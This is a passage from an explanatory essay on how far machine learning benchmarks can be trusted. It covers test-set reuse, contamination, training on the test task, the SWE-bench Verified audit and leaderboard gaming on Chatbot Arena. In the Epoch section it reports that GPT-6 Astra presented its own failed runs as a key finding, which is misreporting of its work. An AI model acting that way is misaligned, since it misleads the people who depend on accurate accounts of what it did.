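The guarantee for a team's score assumes that the team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) proposes an improved algorithm and a new attack that distinguishes it from earlier algorithms.

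### New test sets for old benchmarks

If researchers had behaved like the attacker, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 would have become useless years ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had happened by building new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 from the collection its creators had used, and 10,000 for ImageNet from photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. Then they used the new sets to score models from about a decade of research.

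Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop was equal to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as these examples show.

| Program | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank | Fall in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
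| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 | 0.31 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues reasoned that overfitting would have shrunk these gains, because later models came after more years of tuning on the same images and should have overfitted the most.

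Those slopes make the leaders look better than they should. A program that is 98% accurate makes few mistakes, so even a large proportional increase in mistakes lowers its accuracy by only a few points. PyramidNet's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features program's nearly doubled.

The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison. It uses a simple model from the same paper, in which every image has a difficulty, every program has a skill, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. Under this model, a harder test should lower every program's result by the same amount when accuracies are converted into standard deviations (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1). On CIFAR-10 the drops are about equal, so the leaders show no sign of extra overfitting. On ImageNet the leaders lost slightly more than AlexNet. That could be mild overfitting, or the model could be too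 simple.

### Did the programs overfit, or did the test get harder?

Recht and colleagues split the fall in a program's score into three parts:

old score − new score = overfitting to the old images + difference in difficulty + luck of the draw

With 10,000 images, luck explains at most about one percentage point. To find out how much difficulty matters, they varied how they picked the images. They had asked online workers to select the images that showed a given object, and recorded what share of workers selected each one. They then made three test sets from the same pool and checked all the labels by hand.

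| How they picked the images | Average share of workers selecting an image | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

A reasonable-looking choice about which correctly labelled photographs to include therefore changed the average score by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks after AlexNet.

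The results in the earlier table come from the matched set, which was supposed to be as difficult as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that it was harder. Each share was a noisy estimate from a small number of workers, so some of the new images matched the old ones only by luck. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the shares again and corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop they set out to explain remained unexplained. Overfitting may account for some of those 3.6 points, but most of the drop occurred because the new test was harder.

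Recht and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly stable ranking can't rule out that reusing the test set inflated every program's score by the same amount. Detecting this would require test items that nobody had tuned against, from the same random draw as the old ones.

### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, splits test sets in two, as the Netflix Prize did. It uses the public part for the leaderboard and the hidden private part to choose the winners. The split is usually random, so one part is harder than the other only by chance. If scores are consistently higher on the public part, the likely cause is adaptive overfitting.

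Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. One competition, on recognising spoken words, received 24,263 submissions but had only 3,171 public test items. With that many submissions, the majority-vote attack would score about 99% on a yes-or-no test of that size. In the actual competition, the top tenth of entries scored about one point higher on the private part than on the public part. In another competition, on predicting insurance purchases, the top tenth scored about one point lower on the private part.

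Across the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, most average differences were within two points and spread evenly around zero. Five competitions had larger gaps, which Roelofs and colleagues attribute to faults in the data. One had a public test of 90 items, and another took its data from only seven people. The researchers suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

They did find traces of overfitting. Gaps too large to be due to chance were more common among the top entries than among teams' first attempts, though the effect was usually below one point. John Miller's *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022) rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, and reached a similar conclusion, finding no evidence that reuse had caused overfitting.

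Kaggle results are limited evidence about research for two reasons. First, the private score decides the prize, so entrants have good reason not to trust the public score too much, whereas a researcher who publishes a result on ImageNet gets credit for the public score itself. Second, Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left changes in rank out of their study, because tiny random differences can reorder nearly tied entries. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a paper by competition organisers, goes beyond what the study measured when it cites it as evidence that public leaderboards predict the private order remarkably well.

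### A dataset built to be unlike ImageNet

A new test set built the same way as the original can show whether models overfitted to particular images, but not whether the methods behind them work on other kinds of data. To test the methods, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset that matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but differs from it in most other ways. They picked 1,000 nouns that ImageNet doesn't cover, then searched a web crawl for images whose captions resembled each noun's dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. The images differ enough from ImageNet's that a classifier could tell which dataset an image came from 97% of the time.

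Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on ImageNot. They knew how the designs were expected to rank, and might have kept adjusting a disappointing one until it reached its expected place. To prevent this, they gave every design the same tuning budget and fixed the rules in advance.

All nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. AlexNet's accuracy was about 40%, down from 57% on ImageNet, and the best design, EfficientNet V2, fell from 85% to about 60%. The best design was therefore about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

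In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from this line of work that model rankings "replicate to a surprising degree", whereas accuracies don't carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt therefore calls rankings, rather than scores, "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". On this view, a researcher learns something useful about both designs from the fact that ResNet beats VGG on ImageNet, but newspaper readers learn very little from a report of 85% accuracy at recognising objects.

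### Do the rankings hold everywhere?

Accuracy across the nine designs ranges over 28 points on ImageNet, so an inflation of one point could only reorder programs with similar scores. Some of these did change places. PNASNet led the old ImageNet test, but NASNet, which had been fourth and 0.4 points behind, came first on the new one. A state-of-the-art claim usually rests on a gap of about this size, so the evidence supports the large differences in the ranking much better than it supports each individual record.

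Salaudeen and Hardt also chose influential designs, judging influence partly by whether the main software libraries included them. A design that did well on ImageNet but badly elsewhere would have had few users and probably wouldn't have made the list. The same selection affects any study of famous models. Finding out how often an ImageNet gain failed to transfer would require a sample of forgotten record-holders, and ImageNot doesn't include any.

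Results on practical tasks are less encouraging. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. On several of these datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. ImageNot differs from ImageNet in its classes and labels, but both consist of pictures from the web, which may be why models rank so similarly on the two.

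A benchmark score may also track true accuracy less closely as the benchmark ages. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new, more careful labels for the ImageNet images. The original score tracked accuracy on the new labels closely among the weaker half of the models, but more loosely among the stronger half, where several models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. For models this strong, raising the original score partly means reproducing errors in ImageNet's labels.

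### Why has reuse done so little harm?

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder's rule without knowing it. If they notice only results that clearly beat the record, they learn little from the others. This is plausible for the field as a whole, where most failed attempts remain unpublished, but less so within a laboratory, where people see every score and react to small differences.

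The models also resemble one another. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. As with the winner's curse, this similarity leaves less room for one model to be luckier than its rivals. Even without this effect, ImageNet is large enough to measure 257,397 models to within one point with 95% confidence, provided that nobody uses the scores as feedback. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

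Having many classes also reduces overfitting to a reused test set, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows in theory and experiment. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one when there are only two options, but rules out just one option when there are 1,000.

Researchers also have less freedom than the attacker, who can set each answer separately. They mostly adjust a few settings, each of which affects thousands of answers at once. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) uses this to estimate overfitting from the length of the shortest message that would describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has been asleep since the test set came out. Messages of B bits can describe at most 2^B models, so replacing k with 2^B in the first formula of this section gives a limit on the error. For a 200-bit message and ImageNet's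 50,000 images, the limit is about 3.8 points. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) extends this approach to AI systems that carry out machine learning research.

Fregonara and colleagues tested what happens when people tune settings on the test set. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each of eight model designs on each of five small benchmarks, then picked the best combination using either separate validation data, which is the proper method, or the test set. They repeated this 30 times with different splits of the data, training 36,000 models in total.

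Tuning on the test set raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language benchmark. When all the designs got this advantage, the rankings stayed the same except for two pairs of neighbours that were practically tied. But in 18 of the 40 cases where only one design got it, that design overtook at least one that had beaten it in a fair comparison.

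The ranking therefore survives because every team tunes on the test set a little, and by about the same amount. A team that doesn't, while its rivals do, will look worse than it is. Thirty random attempts are also much weaker than years of deliberate tuning by people who study their mistakes. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for good settings and found no harm in about 60% of them. In the rest, the search chose settings that were truly worse than ones it had already tried.

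### What is left of the Goodhart charge?

Adaptive overfitting is mainly a form of regressional Goodhart with feedback, since each new system inherits some of the luck of the one it builds on. In the worst case, scores would keep rising while true accuracy stayed the same. The evidence rules this out for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 up to 2019, and makes it unlikely for most large Kaggle competitions. The systems that scored higher were better at the task as the benchmark defined it.

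The milder criticism that a record score overstates the winner's accuracy still holds. Reusing a test set seems to inflate scores by a point or less when the set is large and by more when it is small. Scores changed much more when the photographs were replaced, even with new ones collected by the original method. Roelofs and colleagues therefore question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable, and suspect that differences between the test data and the data people later encounter are a more pressing problem.

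These re-tests also can't detect flaws that the new test shares with the old. If someone had rebuilt SNLI by asking new workers to write hypotheses under the same instructions, "nobody" and "sleeping" would probably still have predicted the contradiction label. The rankings would have held, and the scores would still have exaggerated how well the models could infer. A stable ranking is therefore good evidence against adaptive overfitting, but weak evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure.

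Nearly all of this evidence comes from the ImageNet era, when researchers trained models for one task on a fixed training set and compared them by a single score. Hardt does not extend the claim of stable rankings to today's language models, partly because nobody outside the companies that build them knows what data they were trained on. Benchmarks now often report results on many tasks at once, which also gives developers more feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that protection like the Ladder's still holds when the number of separate criteria is small and fixed. In the worst case, though, the number of criteria that removes most of this protection grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions.

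## What does a score mean when the model may have trained for the test?

Developers of language models choose their own training data, unlike entrants in the ImageNet competition. They collect much of it from the web, where benchmark questions also circulate. The people who run a benchmark therefore can't control what a model was trained on, and often can't find out.

Suppose a language model labels 92 of the company's 100 test letters correctly, while last year's model managed 80. The test letters may have been in the new model's training data (contamination), so that it memorised the labels. The developer may instead have trained it on thousands of other letters marked "complaint" or "other". Or the model may have become better at understanding text in general. Memorised labels are useless to the company. Practice on similar letters gives the company what it needs but doesn't help a bank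 that wants contracts summarised, while general improvement helps both.

In principle, the company can tell these explanations apart by testing both models on new letters, or by giving both the same practice and then repeating the old test.

| Reason for the new model's lead | Lead on new letters | Lead on the old letters after equal practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised labels | Disappears | Remains |
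| Practice on similar letters | Remains | Shrinks or disappears |
| General improvement | Remains | Remains |

Some real cases fall between memorising and practising, such as when a model has trained on a paraphrase of a test question.

### How people detect contamination

A developer can search its own training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and texts with the same meaning. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that take forbidden shortcuts, cites earlier findings that a search for identical passages alone misses paraphrased test items, and that test material can also enter the training data through other datasets derived from a benchmark.

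Outsiders have to judge from a model's behaviour whether it trained for the test. One way is to test it on new problems of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular school mathematics test. A model that had memorised GSM8K's answers should score lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

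A small gap between a model's scores on the original test and a fresh copy proves little. If a model can solve 80% of all such problems, the difference between its scores on two sets of 1,000 will have a standard deviation of 1.8 points by chance alone. The copy may also be harder than the original, which was the main reason scores dropped on the rebuilt ImageNet test. But a harder copy lowers every model's score, so a drop in only some models' scores is better evidence of memorisation. A fresh copy can't reveal whether a model practised on similar problems, because such practice raises both scores.

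Another way to keep test material out of training is to use material newer than the model. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) used only models released before 2025 and documents from 2025, including 3,366 from Wikipedia and 44,384 scientific papers, so that none of the models could have trained on the text. This is reliable as long as the dates are right, although a question posted in 2025 may restate one from 2015. Each new generation of models also requires new material.

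A third method is to ask the model to recite a test question or its official answer. Reproducing long, arbitrary details is strong evidence that the model trained on them, but failing to do so is only weak evidence that it didn't, since a model can benefit from text that it can't recite. The method also doesn't measure how much memorization raised the model's score.

### Giving every model the same practice

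Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) judge in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that current methods for detecting what a model trained on achieve "partial success at best". Their paper is mainly about training models on tasks similar to those in the test, which they call training on the test task and don't regard as cheating. Some developers mix questions and answers into the text used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. Others try several mixtures of text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores.

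Developers can also do this deliberately. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. It uses fastText, the simple classifier that exposed SNLI's clues, to predict which documents would rank in the top tenth, and by default keeps only the best-scoring 10% of the text. A search of the selected text for copied test questions might find none.

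Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before the test. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. Afterwards, other athletes took up altitude training, which the organisers didn't ban.

They tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. All were base models, meaning that they had been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to mention practices that could amount to training on the test task. Larger models and longer training raise scores, so the comparison had to allow for computing power. They estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and then fitted

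A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the level of log C below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, α sets how fast accuracy rises with computing power, and ε is random noise. The number of interest is θ, the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

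They gave every model practice by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a particular kind of data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. In a second experiment, they used only older models and fine-tuned some of them in this way, to see whether it would produce the same kind of gap.

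| Comparison | Gap on MMLU | Gap on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer and older models, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training on practice questions therefore produces a gap about as large as the one between newer and older models, and both gaps disappear when all models get the same training. If newer models had led mainly because they had memorised test answers, training all the models on questions outside the test should not have removed that lead.

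Changing the question format also showed that much of the newer models' apparent advantage in knowledge was skill at multiple-choice questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and a test of common sense called HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers listed the four options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Removing the options from MMLU cut their lead there from about seven points to less than one.

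The 19 points on GSM8K are harder to interpret, because hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples probably teach a model some mathematics as well as the format of the test. Someone who wants help with such problems and uses a model as released would be right to prefer a newer one. But it would be wrong to conclude that developers had found a much better way to turn computing power into ability. After models get equal practice, the researchers' estimate of the improvement since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computing power shrinks about sixfold on MMLU and about fivefold on GSM8K.

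The original scores also mislead people choosing a model to adapt. Before practice, the Qwen 1.5 family looked best of three, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal practice, all three families performed about equally well for the amount of computing used to train them. Low scores can also understate what a model could do with practice. The older models needed about 10²² computing operations in pretraining to beat guessing on MMLU without practice, but only about a twentieth as many after 64,000 practice questions.

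### Does equal practice make rankings agree?

ImageNet rankings largely held on other image collections, but rankings of language models often change from one benchmark to the next. Zhang and colleagues examined whether unequal practice was the reason. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, giving 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's τ:

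τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no overall agreement. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after it, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. Ignoring ties, two typical benchmarks ranked about 440 of these pairs in opposite orders before practice and about 220 after it.

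Fine-tuning might have created this agreement. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models by how well they predicted the documents from 2025 before any fine-tuning. These rankings agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78, so the agreement seems to reflect something the models already had.

It is less clear that fine-tuning models on the same data before testing would show which of today's leading models is better. The largest model in the study had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and rankings that mostly put large models above small ones will tend to agree. The study also excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning had unusual effects, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models. Many newer benchmarks come without training data, and some companies make their models difficult to fine-tune.

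Giving models equal practice isn't neutral either, because someone has to choose the practice data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative to this fine-tuning needs only one question with a known answer.

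1. Train the model by reinforcement learning on that single question, so that it learns the format.
2. Have it answer each benchmark question several times, treat its most common answer as correct, and reward it for giving that answer.

The second step uses the test questions but not their answers. When Wang and Heckel trained the model on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, the scores were almost the same. Changing the single starting question changed the MATH500 score by less than one point.

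They then applied the method to a mathematical base model and to versions that other teams had trained further. In published results, those versions led the base model by 27 points on average. Once all the models had practice on the task, the lead almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

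That conclusion needs some caution because the 27 points come from scores in other teams' papers, and differences in how people ran the tests may account for some of the gap. Their method is also a form of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it gives the base model some of the same training as the other teams' methods. The result may only mean that a small amount of this training has most of the effect. That would still count against an elaborate training recipe credited with 27 points. It also fits the re-tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, in which gains from training on worked solutions held up better than gains from reinforcement learning.

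### The life of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination did the most visible damage on SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023 that also had faulty questions. It uses problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Some of these tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

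Many of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers. In August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, and developers routinely reported scores on it when they released new models. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company then stopped reporting scores on it.

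OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests called a function by a name that was not in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another, the tests checked for all three problems that the original programmers had fixed at once, although the description covered only one.

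That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A system that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The true limit could be lower, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, or somewhat higher, since a system can sometimes guess what a faulty test requires.

A model can also use information it memorized in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. One required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software might have added a setting with that name.

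OpenAI then had GPT-5 try to draw memorised material out of three models from different companies. GPT-5 had each task and its official solution, and could vary its questions over 15 turns. Other models graded the answers and checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and staff reviewed the strongest cases. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and produced details of the problem and the fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint.

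These recitations show that all three models had trained on some of the material. OpenAI also says that models which had seen the problems were more likely to succeed, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. It concludes that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world ability. That conclusion is most convincing for scores near the limit, and OpenAI itself says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress when it was new.

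In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, two failures combined. Training on the solutions is an intervention on the answers, even if an unintended one. The faulty tests produced something like a change of regime, the extremal failure in which a proxy works within one range but not beyond it. These tests mattered little while the best systems were still failing hundreds of sound tasks. Once systems had solved most of those, much of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks where remembering the official solution helps more than skill.

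OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same probes found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. The research group Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Equal scores, unequal work

Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

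Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a model's score in an earlier round, in October, was the share of requirements its work met on a checklist for human employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The leaders of that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. They may have met mainly the easier requirements, so this score doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to taking over the task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in that round if an employee had submitted it.

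Goodhart's law is one possible reason the index doesn't match the work. Hong and colleagues mention that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, much as schools prepare pupils for an entrance exam. But they also give two reasons that don't involve such training. Benchmark designers often aim to compare new models with old ones rather than with human workers, and they often choose tasks that are easy to grade.

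Luck could account for part of the gap. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round was about the same size and the difference between two models' scores on a single task has a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference has a standard error of 30/√11, or about nine points. A gap of 17 points is then a little under two standard errors. Six models also form 15 pairs, so at least one pair is more likely to show a large gap by chance, although these two were an obvious pair to compare.

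A single score may also hide differences in the models' strengths, as it did for their predecessors. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research, and in October the models did worse on such open-ended work than on clearly defined tasks. If Fable 5.2 is better at open-ended work, an index built mostly from easily graded tasks would not reflect that, even if no developer had ever trained for a benchmark. This would be a problem of construct validity. In October, the index also agreed fairly well with performance on Epoch's tasks, where Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place.

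*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newer models differently on another test of practical work, with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite poor results in software engineering. GDPx had come out only that month, so developers had little time to train for it. If GPT-6.2 Astra ranked high on Epoch's index mainly because it was trained for benchmarks, it should have done worse on a new test. Different skills and small samples therefore seem more likely to explain most of the 17 points. Giving the models equal practice would test this more directly, but companies would have to let outsiders fine-tune their models.

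## How can a company raise its rank without improving its model?

Besides training for a test, a company can raise its rank by choosing which versions to enter, how many to try first and which scores the public sees. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), a website that has ranked language models by popular vote since 2023. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, it became the de facto standard for comparing language models, partly because visitors can ask new questions every day, which should make the test hard to prepare for.

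### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a question and gets two answers from unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better one or declares a tie, and only then sees the names. As Arena's *FAQ* explains, the site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests that resembles chess ratings. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ such that

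P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 in three votes out of four. The site estimates the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can also use shared opponents to compare two models that have never been paired in a vote. It publishes the strengths as ratings on a logarithmic scale. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes against the lower-rated model, and a 17-point lead means winning about 52%.

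The rating measures popularity directly but is only a proxy for accuracy or usefulness, since a visitor may prefer a friendly, neatly formatted answer that is wrong.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a rating of 1417 on the Arena, enough for second place. The announcement attributed this rating to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

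Three days later, the Arena's organisers said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of its contests and said they would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

Part of the experimental version's success came from presentation. The site can add features of an answer's style to the statistical model to separate the effect of style from that of content. With this "style control", the experimental version fell from second to fifth place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The correction covers only the features the site measures, so voters may also have responded to other aspects of the model's style. The released version was decent for its time, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks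 it 15th of the 101 models then on its combined index.

Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account may be second-hand, because he had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

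### Publishing the best of many variants

Meta had also tested many versions privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* combined records covering 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found 27 anonymous variants from Meta on the main Arena in March 2025 alone, and 16 more on its separate leaderboard for image questions. Google had ten anonymous variants on the main Arena between January and March, and university laboratories had none. The paper identified who had built each anonymous model by asking the model itself, so some of these attributions may be wrong. The practice was certainly common, though. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

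A company that tests N variants and publishes only the best score gets an advantage over one that submits a single model. If R̂ₖ is the measured rating of variant k, and the variants are equally good on average, then

E[max(R̂₁, …, R̂_N)] > E[R̂ₖ]

A company can raise its rank by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the highest rating, partly because the highest rating tends to be a lucky one (the winner's curse). Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each receives 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The standard error of each win rate is 0.5/√1000, or about 1.6 percentage points, which corresponds to about 11 rating points. The best of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard errors above the mean, so the published rating would be about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes each, it would be about 13 points too high.

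The other reason is that variants differ. One may write longer or more cheerful answers, and a company that sees the votes can release the variant voters like best. Voters really do prefer that variant, so this part of the gain isn't an error in the rating, but the variant may not be better for other purposes.

The researchers simulated the combined effect for variants with an average rating of 1200, but their paper is inconsistent about the result. Its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from twenty. The simulation shows that testing more variants helps, but not by how much, because the gain depends on how widely the simulated ratings vary. In another simulation, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger competitor that submitted only one model.

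The researchers also tried this on the real Arena. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model for text and images, without telling the organisers they were the same. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Choosing the better of two such copies would raise the rating by about six points on average. The researchers then submitted two different candidates for the final version of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them.

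### Practising on the visitors' questions

A company that tests more models also gets more data. Companies that run their own models receive every question the Arena sends to those models, while companies whose models run on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data involving their models. When the researchers increased the number of variants they tested from one to three, their share of the Arena's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 models with downloadable weights combined.

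A company can use old questions to prepare for new ones because visitors often ask the same things. In January 2025, visitors repeated 7.3% of the December 2024 questions word for word. The range of topics is also narrow in places. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

To measure how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size.

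| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

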